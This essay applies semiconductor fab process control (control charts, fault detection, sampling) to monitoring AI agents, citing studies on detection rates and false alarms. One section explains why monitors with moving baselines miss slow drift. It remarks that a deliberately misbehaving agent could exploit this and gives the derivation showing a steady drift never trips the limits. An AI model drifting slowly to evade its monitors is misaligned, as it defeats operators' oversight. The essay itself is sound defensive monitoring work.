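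Engineers can raise each chart's alarm threshold so that the whole set gives a false alarm only once every 370 hours. Each Shewhart chart would then need limits of about 4.2 sigma and would take roughly 1,450 samples to detect a one-sigma shift. CUSUM slows down far less, because its detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Making its false alarms 100 times rarer adds ln(100)/0.5, or about nine, samples, so it would detect the shift after about 20.

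This correction is stricter than necessary when the charts are related. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) makes this point about searches across many measures. For example, charts of an agent's tool calls and running time will often raise alarms at the same time. Engineers can instead combine related measurements into one statistic, as fabs do with machine signals.

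Even with stricter limits, some alarms matter more than others, and Zwetsloot and colleagues advise ranking them so that engineers deal with the most critical problems first. They also warn against treating every detectable change as important. If a process has plenty of room within its specification, engineers can widen the limits or increase the slack. Similarly, an agent that starts making 3% more tool calls may have changed without causing a problem.

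### What these run lengths assume

The figures above apply when readings are normally distributed and independent of each other, and the engineer knows the true mean and standard deviation. All three conditions can fail for agents.

Many measures of agents are far from normally distributed. In the game-building experiment, nearly all the sampled actions served the task, so a chart with symmetric limits could easily have an upper limit above 100%. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend setting limits from percentiles of the data in such cases.

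The assumption that readings are independent is a bigger problem, because an agent's steps build on each other. If high readings tend to follow high readings, a chart designed for independent data can give many false alarms. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from those before it and chart the prediction errors. A simpler option for agents is to plot one number per run, since runs that start with a fresh context and separate files should depend less on each other.

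The baseline is only an estimate, often based on 25 groups of four or five readings. In the textbook chapter's simulations of this setup, the estimated standard deviation was more than 10% too low about a tenth of the time. An estimate 10% too low would put the intended three-sigma limits at 2.7 sigma, and false alarms would come every 144 samples instead of every 370. Gandy and Kvaloy (2013) correct for this by resampling the baseline data and widening the limits. In the chapter's example with 100 baseline readings, the EWMA multiplier rises from 2.938 to 3.384, which gives 90% confidence that false alarms are at least as rare as intended.

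A developer with only ten comparable runs will have a much less certain baseline and may need a new one after each update to the agent.

Developers will overestimate a chart's false-alarm rate if they ignore past runs that ended without an alarm. Suppose a chart's true average run length is 370 steps but every run ends after 200. Averaging only the false alarms that occurred gives about 92 steps. In *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026) use a method from medicine that treats a run without an alarm like a patient who is still alive when a study ends. They estimate the share of runs that would still have had no alarm at each step, and the area under that curve is the average run length. This would give about 155 steps in the example, which is still too low because the runs contain no data after step 200. If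 the false-alarm rate is constant, a developer can instead divide the total number of steps by the number of alarms.

The most serious problem is choosing a measurement that the change does not affect. Song proves that if a measurement has the same distribution before and after a change, no test based on it can detect that change more often than it gives false alarms. An agent that starts searching the wrong database may make as many tool calls as before, so no threshold on the number of calls would reveal the change, but a chart of which databases it queries might.

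### Detecting the start of a hallucination

CUSUM has already been tried on language models at a much smaller scale than a whole run. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats the first unsupported token in a generated text as a change in a process and measures how many more tokens pass before a detector flags it. Human annotators had marked hallucinations in 943 of the 2,700 test texts.

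At each token, the detectors received 33 signals, including the probability that the model had assigned to the token and a measure of whether the source material supported the text. For signals this complex, the simple deviation y − k is no longer a good measure of evidence. The general form of CUSUM adds the logarithm of how much likelier the signals are in hallucinated text than in faithful text:

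S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln[ p₁(X) / p₀(X) ]).

Nobody knows the probabilities p₁ and p₀, so Itkin trained a neural network to estimate the evidence. The results below are for detectors that average one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens.

| Detector | Delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Non-linear score for each token | 17.9 | 40% |
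| Neural network with a threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Neural network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The fastest detector also missed the most hallucinations. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the text, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm rate was also high for practical use. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, so a detector would give about one false alarm per text even with no hallucination present.

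Most of the gain in speed came from better measurement. The fastest detector in the table was 19.3 tokens faster than the slowest. Replacing the linear score with a non-linear one accounted for 12.9 of those tokens and adding CUSUM for 4.5, while the remaining 1.9 were within the margin of error. Even with CUSUM, a detector that assumed the 33 signals were normally distributed and unrelated took about 41 tokens, slower than the linear score without CUSUM.

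Lorden's bound suggests that an ideal detector could respond in about 1.3 tokens, which is ln(100) divided by 3.5, Itkin's estimate of D. But the trained network extracted only 0.78 units of evidence per token from its signals, less than a quarter of that estimate. The bound also treats successive tokens as independent although their signals overlap, so the true minimum is probably higher.

Hallucinations are hard for CUSUM to catch because they are short. Hallucinated passages in this data averaged about 11 tokens, so a typical one was over by the time the fastest detector raised an alarm. A factory fault usually persists until somebody fixes it, which gives CUSUM time to accumulate evidence. A bad system prompt persists too, so CUSUM is probably better suited to charting results across an agent's runs than to catching brief errors within one.

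### Fixed and moving baselines

An agent's normal behaviour can change for good reasons, for example when it learns new facts or its users give it different work. Its operator has to decide whether to compare it with the original baseline or with its recent behaviour.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) compared the two approaches in a simulation of five agents that used GPT-4o mini. The agents answered 50 questions from their own stored notes. The right answers to 40 questions never changed, while the answers to the other 10 changed from time to time, and most agents could learn the new answers only by asking other agents. At each step, the researchers reduced the state of the whole group to one number by comparing all the agents' answers with those at other times.

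The researchers first calculated fixed limits from steps 100 to 300. The number later drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. Preventing the agents from updating their notes would have stopped the drift but made the agents worse. In a version where the agents kept old answers, their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance. When the researchers recalculated the limits at every step from the previous 200 steps, the number stayed mostly inside them.

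They then made one agent replace its answers with a stock phrase more and more often, up to 75% of the time. The chart with moving limits easily detected this change when it took 10 steps. When it took 800 steps, the limits moved with it and the chart mostly raised no alarm, even as the other agents' accuracy gradually declined. An agent that misbehaved deliberately could exploit the same weakness.

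Slow changes also caused fewer alarms than fast ones when the researchers repeated each condition 100 times, using a simpler program instead of the language model to save money. The simulated agents did little except look up and exchange answers, so the experiment is better evidence about moving limits than about how real agents drift.

Moving limits also give an operator only a short time to catch a sudden shift. Helm and colleagues prove that once the window contains only readings from after the shift, the alarm rate returns to the false-alarm rate. Even fixed limits would catch a one-sigma shift within 20 samples only 37% of the time. CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same problem. It keeps the evidence accumulated while the shift was entering the window but adds none afterwards.

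### Why moving limits miss a steady drift

Their formulas for the limits also show why a steady drift can continue indefinitely without an alarm. Suppose a measurement has no noise and rises by a at every step, so that x(t) = a × t. The moving baseline uses the previous w readings, from x(t−1) back to x(t−w). Their mean is a × (t − (w+1)/2), so the latest reading is above it by

a × (w + 1)/2.

The drift also spreads out the readings in the window. The standard deviation of w equally spaced values is

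a × √( w(w + 1)/12 ).

Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

√( 3(w + 1)/w ),

which is close to √3, or 1.73, for any long window. With 200 readings it is 1.74, and even with the shortest possible window of two it is only 2.12. The three-sigma limits never raise an alarm. The slope a has cancelled out, so this is true however fast the measurement rises. A faster drift moves the latest reading further from the mean, but widens the limits in proportion.

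Random noise causes some alarms, but few. With normal noise and a long window, the alarm rate is highest when the process drifts by about 2.4 times the noise's standard deviation over one window. Even then, the chart raises only about one alarm every 140 samples, compared with one every 370 when the process is stable. An operator could easily mistake those alarms for chance. Faster drift causes fewer alarms, and at 10 standard deviations per window they almost disappear. A steep drift may still set off an alarm when it begins, while most of the readings in the window are from before it.

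By contrast, if a process drifts by 0.01σ per sample, a Shewhart chart with fixed limits gives its first alarm after about 90 samples on average. After 300 samples, the mean has reached the limit and half of new readings fall outside it.

### Keeping a frozen reference

An operator can use both baselines at once. The moving limits catch sudden departures from recent behaviour. A separate chart compares the same measurements with a frozen reference from a period when somebody checked that the agent was working well. If only the frozen chart raises an alarm, the agent's behaviour has probably changed a lot in small steps, and a person has to find out whether the change was legitimate.

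This does not fully resolve the dilemma, because the frozen chart will still flag useful learning. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can accept every legitimate change and catch every harmful one. But a false alarm does less damage if it prompts a review instead of automatically stopping the agent. The review gives the operator a reason either to accept the new behaviour as the baseline or to correct it.

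Such a review needs a clear standard, or the operator may reset the limits whenever they are inconvenient. Advantive's *Quality Advisor* recommends recalculating limits only if the process has changed significantly, the cause is understood, the cause is expected to remain, and there is enough data from the changed process. A planned switch to a new model could meet all four conditions after enough runs. An unexplained rise in skipped tests would fail the second condition, so the old limits should stay.

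Drift can occur without raising an alarm. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise regularly comparing the mean and spread of recent readings that raised no alarm with the original estimates. In factories, this can reveal slow changes such as equipment wear.

Fabs also use physical references. Engineers repeatedly measure a reference wafer of known thickness to check whether the metrology tool has drifted. They compare machines that do the same job with one that performs well, often called a golden tool. After maintenance, they requalify a machine by processing test wafers and return it to production only if the results meet set limits. The golden tool can wear too, so a fab that compared its machines only with each other could miss a drift they all shared.

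The nearest equivalent to a reference wafer for agents is a set of tasks whose known answers don't change. The 40 questions with permanent answers in Helm and colleagues' simulation could have served this purpose. Learning new facts should not make an agent get those questions wrong, so a fall in accuracy would point to a fault. A developer could run such tasks on a schedule and after every change to the model, prompt or tools, much as a fab requalifies a machine after maintenance.

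A fab cannot keep an unworn copy of a machine for comparison, but a developer who still has the old model and harness can run them beside the current version on the same tasks. If only the current version does badly, the cause is probably in the agent. If both do badly on tasks that the old version used to pass, something in the environment has probably changed.

A reference wafer works because the metrology tool measures it the same way it measures the product. Reference tasks are less reliable, because an agent may handle a short, familiar test correctly but make mistakes on a long job with a messy history. The tasks need to resemble the live work, and as that work changes, the operator must add new tasks and keep some old ones for comparison.

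## Fault detection from machine signals and agent logs

A chart of film thickness can't raise an alarm until someone measures the film, but the machine's sensors record data during the run. Fault detection and classification (FDC) uses that data to look for faults before anyone measures the wafer. An operator might be able to use an agent's log the same way before anyone checks the agent's work.

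### From a sensor trace to a stopped machine

Some etching tools remove material with a plasma, an electrically charged gas. *Generative Pre-Training of Time-Series Data for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) uses a public dataset with six signals from an etching process: the radio-frequency power supplied, the power reflected, the chamber pressure, a direct-current voltage, and the light emitted at two wavelengths. A trace is the record of one signal over one run. By 2017, fab machines typically took about ten readings a second (Moyne and Iskandar, *Big Data Analytics for Smart Manufacturing*, 2017). At that rate, a one-minute etch produces 600 readings per sensor.

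The FDC software divides each trace into time windows, such as power-on, the steady part of the etch and the shutdown. It then computes a few summary statistics for each window, like the mean, the maximum, the standard deviation and the time the signal takes to settle. The windows matter because an average over the whole run can hide a short fault. If the power drops by 30% for two seconds, the mean over a 60-second run falls by only 1%, but the mean over a five-second window around the drop falls by 12%.

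Each statistic has its own limits, and a value outside them raises an alarm. Engineers classify the alarm by linking it to a known fault. A rise in reflected power, for instance, suggests that the plasma isn't absorbing power properly. The system can then stop the machine before it takes another wafer. Cimetrix, which sells software for collecting this data, says that "if FDC is down, the tool is down". It also says false alarms often force fabs to take equipment out of production.

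Moyne and Iskandar, who worked for the equipment maker Applied Materials, reported that most effective systems at the time checked each signal separately. Experts chose the signals, statistics and limits, and decided what each alarm meant. Setting up one machine often took up to two weeks, and the result could still produce too many false or missed alarms. They also described newer software that partly automates finding the windows by looking for shapes such as steps, spikes and ramps. On public etch data, it gave fewer false and missed alarms than whole-trace statistics or windows chosen by hand.

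FDC depends on repetition, which agents' work often lacks. Recurring jobs, such as processing each day's invoices, come closest to providing it. On one-off tasks, a long run with many tool calls may just mean the task was hard.

### Faults that show only in the relationship between sensors

To keep false alerts rare, separate limits for each signal have to widen as engineers add signals. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a system testing 100,000 channels every second would need limits of about 6.8 sigma to average one false alert every ten days. Separate limits also miss faults that change how two signals relate without making either one extreme.

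Engineers deal with both problems by using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns in which signals usually vary together. Suppose a chamber's gas flow and pressure have a correlation of 0.9 in normal runs, because extra gas raises the pressure. Let z₁ and z₂ be the two readings, each expressed as the number of standard deviations from its mean. The two components are

t₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, with variance 1.9

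t₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, with variance 0.1.

The first component describes flow and pressure moving together, which accounts for 95% of the normal variation. Engineers keep it as their model and treat the second as residual. Hotelling's T-squared measures how unusual a run is within the model, and squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far the run departs from it:

T² = t₁²/1.9

SPE = t₂².

With more sensors, T² is the sum of t²/variance over the components the engineers keep. SPE is the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings and the readings the model reconstructs from those components. If the two readings in this example are jointly normal, limits of 9 for T² and 0.9 for SPE each give the same false-alarm rate as a three-sigma chart.

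| Run | Gas flow (z₁) | Pressure (z₂) | T² (limit 9) | SPE (limit 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +1.5 | +1.5 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Unusual size | +4 | +4 | 16.8, alarm | 0 |
| Broken correlation | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 4.5, alarm |

In the last run, both readings are well inside three sigma, so separate charts would raise no alarm. But high flow with low pressure may mean that the flow sensor is wrong or that gas is leaving the chamber too fast. Engineers can usually break an alarm down to see which sensors contributed most. Here both contribute equally, so the statistic doesn't show which one to check first.

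A controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a valve automatically closes to keep the pressure steady, the pressure looks normal and only the valve position changes. The monitor in *OperAItor* (2026) therefore includes the controllers' outputs among the 42 signals it tracks from a simulated chemical process.

PCA also assumes that signals are linearly related. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) tested it on a simulated chemical plant with many feedback loops, and PCA detected none of the faults. Methods that allow for nonlinear relationships did better.

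The same idea could apply to a coding agent whose file edits and test runs normally rise together. A session with many edits and few tests might stay within the limits for each count and still break the pattern. But an anomaly isn't necessarily a fault, as Moyne and Iskandar point out about machines. The agent might have been correcting spelling in the documentation, which wouldn't require tests.

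### Virtual metrology and resets after maintenance

Virtual metrology predicts the product measurement itself from the sensor signals. For example, *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) uses process signals and the light from the plasma to predict etch depth across the wafer, and compares the predictions with real measurements at 89 points. A fab can get such an estimate for every wafer, including those it never measures.

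Both the predictions and the FDC limits depend on the machine's signals keeping the same relationship to the product. Maintenance can change that relationship suddenly. After a technician recalibrates a pressure sensor, for example, the old limits may flag good runs and miss bad ones. Engineers then have to collect data from new runs and reset the limits. They also have to measure the product itself to confirm that those runs were good, because otherwise the new limits could be based on a machine that was repaired badly.

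Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, show how inaccurate a fixed model can become over time. They predicted a feature's size after etching in two production datasets, of 899 and 5,798 wafers. They fitted the models to the earliest quarter of each dataset and tested them on the last 60%. A fixed linear model had an R² of about −0.6 on both datasets, which is worse than guessing the average every time (an R² of 0). Perfect predictions would have an R² of 1.

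A model that corrected itself after every wafer scored 0.96 on the first dataset but only 0.21 on the second. Much of the gain came from tracking recent prediction errors, both overall and for each machine and chamber. Without this tracking, the score on the first dataset fell to −0.44. The model also received each wafer's true measurement straight after predicting it, so it would correct itself more slowly in a fab that measures only some wafers. Virtual metrology can estimate results for the unmeasured wafers, but it still needs real measurements to correct its model.

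### How many faults these systems catch

Fabs rarely publish their data, so there are few public figures on how well FDC works. One of the best-known public datasets is UCI Machine Learning Repository's *SECOM* (2008), which has 591 signals for each of 1,567 production units. Of these units, 104 failed a later in-house test. The simple classifiers published with the dataset caught 48% to 60% of the failures and wrongly flagged 22% to 28% of the good units. One of the better ones caught 59% with a false-alarm rate of 26%, or about 61 correct alarms and 383 false ones. About one alarm in seven was correct.

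Newer models also vary a lot from task to task. *Detecting Defective Wafers Via Modular Networks* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) used data from Seagate factories to predict which wafers would fail various quality measurements. Its model had an AUC between 0.63 and 0.91 across 11 tasks. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen bad wafer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. These results show that physical signals don't always reveal a bad product, even in a factory.

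### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can have impressive error rates and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose one run in 1,000 is faulty, and the detector catches 95% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In 100,000 runs, there are 100 faulty ones, and the detector catches 95. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good runs. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, if p is the share of runs that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

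share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

With the same detector, the share of alarms that are real rises to 49% if one run in 100 is faulty and to 91% if one in ten is. If only one run in 1,000 is faulty, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real.

A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If such a test had the same error rates and examined the 1,094 flagged runs, it would keep about 90 of the real faults and only 10 of the false alarms. Repeating the same test is less useful, because whatever caused an error the first time may cause it again. OperAItor confirms a fault only when a statistic stays above its limit for three samples in a row. If each sample had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would happen about once in a million tries, but neighbouring samples from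 one machine are rarely independent.

If only 9% of alarms are real, the operator checks about 12 runs for every fault found. This can still be worthwhile if missing a fault is worse than doing 12 checks. The danger is alarm fatigue, which *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) describes as a loss of trust in the detection system. An operator who has just dismissed ten alarms may check the next one less carefully.

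Agents currently fail at many tasks far more often than once in 1,000 runs, so an alarm about an agent is more likely to be real. But as agents improved, a larger share of alarms would be false unless the monitors improved too.

### What agent logs reveal

An agent's log can show which tools it called, what inputs it gave them, what they returned, which files changed, how long each step took and how many tokens it used. Some faults are easy to see in these records. An agent stuck in a loop repeats the same call, and one with a broken tool keeps getting error messages.

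In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested how well failures can be detected from such records. They ran two multi-agent systems, a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant, and reduced each run to 16 features, such as token use, running time and number of steps. They labelled a run anomalous if it took the wrong path, hit an error, or called any agent or tool more than once.

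The best detector that learned from both normal and anomalous runs was 98% accurate on the stock assistant and 95% on the writing assistant. A detector that learned only from normal runs was 96% and 90% accurate. Training only on normal runs is more practical, since an operator usually has plenty of them and few labelled failures. But more than 60% of the runs were anomalous, so accuracy is a poor guide to everyday use. The published figures imply that the detector trained on normal runs wrongly flagged about 3% of the stock assistant's normal runs and 24% of the writing assistant's. If only one run in 100 were anomalous, about 23% of this detector's alarms would be correct for the stock assistant and 4% for the writing assistant.

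The labels also made the task easier because they counted any repeated tool call as an anomaly, which probably explains why the number of tool calls was among the strongest predictors. A real agent may have a good reason to search twice. The anomalies that both detectors missed tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without looping or producing an error.

Other detectors analyze the agent's steps directly. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small model to check whether an agent's plan suits its task and whether the steps form a sensible sequence. The model caught 86% to 92% of failures in outside datasets and took 32 milliseconds per check, at least 17 times faster than using a language model as the judge.

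In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to find the exact step where a run went wrong, so that an operator would know how far back to go. They took good runs, inserted an error at one step and had a language model continue from there. A small model trained on these examples caught 82% of the faulty runs, and in 54% of cases it identified the right step and gave a roughly matching description of the error. Four small models without this training caught between 28% and 70%, and none located more than 10% of the errors. Larger current models might do better. Half of the test runs were faulty, so in normal use a much smaller share of the alarms would be real.

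### A monitor that watches each step

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that is closer to FDC. The monitor receives measurements of each step, including its text, the model's uncertainty about each token, the tool called and any errors. A small network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next step's measurements. CUSUM then adds up the prediction errors separately for each type of measurement, and the monitor raises an alarm if any total gets too high. The monitor takes less than a millisecond per step.

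Dubey tested it on live agents, mostly small models, after deliberately introducing faults. Detection rates varied widely between the sets of runs.

| Fault | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48–100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Garbled tool result | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

The monitor detected strange behaviour much better than bad information. Adding measures of content, such as whether a search result matched the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%. No monitor of this type that Dubey tried detected slow changes of goal, even with CUSUM. If each step follows predictably from the last, there may be little prediction error for CUSUM to add up.

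Changing the model had much the same effect as maintenance on a machine. Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model, Qwen2.5 7B, and used it on another, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. Its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing, and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy runs from the new model, the AUC rose to 0.89. Refitting takes under two seconds, so most of the work is collecting runs and confirming that they are healthy. An operator who skips recalibration after a model update may get many false alarms from a healthy agent.

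### Wrong answers that look normal

The main objection to using FDC on agents is that a faulty agent can look normal, whereas a faulty machine usually leaves physical evidence. A leaking valve changes the pressure even if nobody is looking for a leak. An agent that relies on a false statement can still write a fluent report in the usual time, with the usual number of tool calls.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a case from a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. A malformed character caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake saved the error messages where research notes for a language model should have been. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine digest. Each later component worked normally, so the monitoring system raised no alarm.

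Wu documented 22 silent failures in this system over eight weeks. A person reading the output discovered about 70% of them, while thousands of automated tests mostly kept passing. The 70% figure makes the tests look worse than they were, because Wu studied only failures that had already got past them. The study also covers only one system, and that system's operator helped classify the failures. Still, these cases support the objection that an agent can turn an obvious error into a normal-looking result.

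The objection is weaker when the log contains enough information to check the answer. A pressure trace is only indirect evidence of etch depth, but an agent's log may contain every number that should go into a total. Dubey wrote simple checks that recalculated the total from the tool results and tested whether the agent had made every required call. On the same 120 runs, about half of which had failed, the checks did much better than the monitor.

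| | Failures caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey designed the checks after looking at failures in those runs, so the 120 new runs collected afterwards are a fairer test. In the new runs, the two checks together caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. But zero false alarms in 127 healthy runs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.3%. At that rate, if only one run in 1,000 failed, about 96% of the alarms would be false. The evidence is stronger for another of Dubey's checks, which tests whether a tool's result has a valid format. It raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the cases in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's information.

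These checks work only when the developer knows what a correct run must contain. A language model can judge more open-ended work, but it also misses some kinds of fault. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases with corrupted information. The behaviour monitor caught all the corrupted cases in the same runs. Since the model and the monitor miss different faults, using both is likely to help more than running either one twice.

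None of these methods can reliably catch a wrong value that looks right. When a database switches currency, for example, the agent makes its usual calls, the results have the right format and the total adds up. To find the error, the operator has to compare some of the prices with another source.

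## Sampling: how much is exposed before a change is seen

Checking an agent's work against another source takes time or money, so operators usually check only some of it. Fabs usually measure only some of their wafers for the same reason. Once a fault starts, the amount of material at risk grows until somebody stops the machine. The total depends on how often the fab measures, how many measurements it takes to raise an alarm, and how quickly people get the results and respond.

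### Calculating material at risk

Suppose a machine processes r lots an hour and the fab measures one lot in every s. A fault can start anywhere between two measured lots, so about s/2 lots go through before the next measurement. If the control chart takes N samples on average to raise an alarm (its average run length after the change), the remaining N − 1 samples add s lots each. The machine also keeps running for m hours while the fab waits for the measurement, and for another a hours until somebody acts on it. On average,

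material at risk = s × (N − ½) + r × (m + a).

For example, a machine might process two lots an hour, with one lot in five measured and a total delay of four hours.

| Fault and chart | Samples to alarm | Lots exposed by sampling | Lots exposed by delays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious at the first sample | 1 | 2.5 | 8 | 10.5 |
| 3σ shift, Shewhart | 2.0 | 7.5 | 8 | 15.5 |
| 1σ shift, CUSUM | 10.4 | 49.5 | 8 | 57.5 |
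| 1σ shift, Shewhart | 44 | 217.5 | 8 | 225.5 |

When a fault is obvious, most of the exposure comes from the delays, so getting results faster reduces it more than taking extra measurements. The delays hardly matter when the fault is small.

Fabs often use a simpler count. Nduhura-Munga, Rodriguez-Verjan and colleagues define material at risk in *A Literature Review on Sampling Techniques in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2013) as the lots a machine processes between two checks, so measuring one lot in five limits the material at risk to five lots. Le Quéré, Dauzère-Pérès and colleagues explain in *Dynamic Sampling for Risk Minimization in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2020) that this count assumes a faulty machine stays faulty until somebody repairs it and measurements are never wrong. The second assumption is optimistic, since a small shift can go unnoticed for dozens of samples.

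For agents, the first assumption is also doubtful. A bad system prompt affects every run until someone fixes it, so checking one run in five will eventually expose it. But a summary that drops one of the user's conditions may spoil only the run in which it occurs, and checking later runs won't catch it. Sampling can estimate how often such one-off faults happen, but only a check on every run can stop them all.

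Exposed product may still be good. In *Variation Reduction in a Wafer Fabrication Line through Inspection Optimization*, Bean (1997) worked with an Intel fab to estimate the expected loss as the exposed volume multiplied by the probability that a die is defective. For example, a fault that affects 60% of the wafers and 5% of the dice on each affected wafer ruins 3% of the exposed dice. The estimate covers both the product waiting between the fault and the next inspection and the product that gets past inspection.

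Inspections work best soon after the step where the fault occurred. Bean divided the production process into 29 modules, and engineers rated one type of inspection tool as highly effective at first but useless about ten modules later. More bad lots also made the source easier to identify, so engineers hoped for more defective material. Bean projected that better-placed inspections would gain one production line more than $837,000 a week.

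### Small faults that overlap

Fabs usually find catastrophic faults quickly. Price and Sutherland, in *Process Watch*, argue that smaller excursions tend to cost more in total because they sometimes last for weeks. In their example, a small excursion exposes about 2.5 lots with good inspection and about 40 with poor inspection. These figures are weak evidence of how much a typical fab would gain from better inspection, because they are illustrative and both authors worked for KLA-Tencor, which sells inspection equipment.

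The reasoning behind them is sound, though, because noisy measurements hide small changes. In an earlier column, Sutherland and Price give the example of a fab that normally finds 40 to 60 defects on each wafer. To save money, it starts inspecting only half of each wafer and doubling the count. Chance now affects how many defects fall in the inspected half, so the estimates range from 24 to 84. The fab must either accept many more false alarms or raise its upper limit from 61 to 85 and miss more real faults. In general, if noise doubles a measurement's standard deviation, a two-sigma shift becomes a one-sigma shift, and a Shewhart chart needs 44 samples to detect it instead of 6.3.

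Small faults can also together look like a different problem. Price and Sutherland imagine ten small excursions in a process with 1,000 steps and a normal yield of 90%. Each excursion reduces yield by 2% and lasts until the fab detects it ten lots later. The excursions start and stop at different times, but together reduce the average yield to about 80%. If all ten were active all the time, yield would be about 74% (0.9 × 0.98^10), so 80% corresponds to five or six active at once.

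Engineers who look only at the final yield may conclude that the process can yield only 80%. They might then run experiments to improve it while the real causes of the loss keep changing. Routine maintenance may end a fault before anyone notices it. Price and Sutherland recommend monitoring individual machines more closely.

An operator could make the same mistake with an agent. If an outdated search index and a tool that sometimes times out lower the agent's success rate from 90% to 80%, the operator may blame the model. Switching to another model would fix neither problem. Calculating a separate success rate for the runs that used each tool would make the causes easier to find.

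### How much to inspect

Fabs inspect more when an escape would do more harm. *Monitoring for excursions in automotive fabs*, by Price, Rathert and Sutherland, compared automotive and non-automotive production at fabs that make both kinds of chip with the same feature sizes. The automotive chips went through 1.5 to 2 times as many defect inspection steps, and the fabs sampled more lots and more wafers per lot. A typical automotive fab therefore needed 50% more inspection and measurement capacity. All three writers also worked for KLA, but their comparison uses benchmarking data, so it is better evidence than the yield illustration.

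A fab that inspects five wafers from a lot of 25 has an 80% chance of missing a single bad one. Many automotive fabs have therefore added faster, less sensitive tools that scan nearly 150 wafers an hour. An agent's operator could similarly apply quick automatic checks to every run and carefully review only a sample. That sample could be larger for agents that make payments than for those that draft internal notes.

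But adding inspections can increase exposure if the fab lacks the capacity to do them. Rodriguez Verjan, Dauzère-Pérès and Pinaton simulated this in *Impact of Control Plan Design on Tool Risk Management* (2011), using data from an STMicroelectronics fab on about 5,500 lots and more than 100 machines. They measured exposure as the maximum number of wafers at risk on each machine, averaged across machines, with the fab's existing strategy set to 100%. At the lowest inspection capacity they tested, exposure was 140%. Adding 50 inspection points in one arrangement raised it to 198%, which they attribute to longer queues for the measuring tools. With unlimited capacity, the same 50 points cut exposure from 58% to 42%.

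Human reviewers of agents' work could have the same problem. Suppose a reviewer can check ten runs a day on average. If runs arrive at random and review times vary at random, the average time until a result is

1 / (10 − number of runs sent per day).

If eight runs are reviewed a day, each result takes half a day. If 9.5 are reviewed, each result takes two days. For an agent that does 200 runs a day, the extra reviews shorten the gap between reviewed runs from 25 runs to 21, but the longer delay increases the number of runs exposed while waiting for a result from 100 to 400.

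Choosing better samples can reduce exposure without adding work. In the same simulation, exposure fell by 27% at full capacity when lots were chosen by how much measuring each one would reduce the number of wafers at risk. One lot can give information about several of the machines that processed it, so the most useful lot is often one that has passed through machines nobody has checked recently. For agents, an operator could prioritise runs that used a recently changed prompt or a tool whose results nobody has verified recently.

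### A daily test of a coding agent

MarginLab, an independent company, runs a public test that shows how much sampling it takes to detect a small change in an agent. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, it runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on 50 tasks a day from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. The company records the share of tasks passed, along with running time, token use and tool calls.

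Suppose the agent normally passes 58% of tasks. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the daily score is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 50) = 7.0 percentage points.

About 95% of scores will then be within 1.96 standard deviations, or 13.7 points, of the average. The agent could pass 46% one day and 70% the next without having changed. Combining scores from several days helps, but the noise falls only with the square root of the number of tasks.

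| Tasks | Days | Calculated 95% range | MarginLab's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | ±13.7 points | ±13.8 points |
| 350 | 7 | ±5.2 | ±4.8 |
| 1,400 | 28 | ±2.6 | ±2.3 |

A real fall exactly as large as the threshold would cross it only about half the time. To detect a fall from 58% to 54% with 80% probability (known as 80% power), the number of tasks has to be about

[ (1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42) + 0.84 × √(0.54 × 0.46)) / 0.04 ]² ≈ 1,200.

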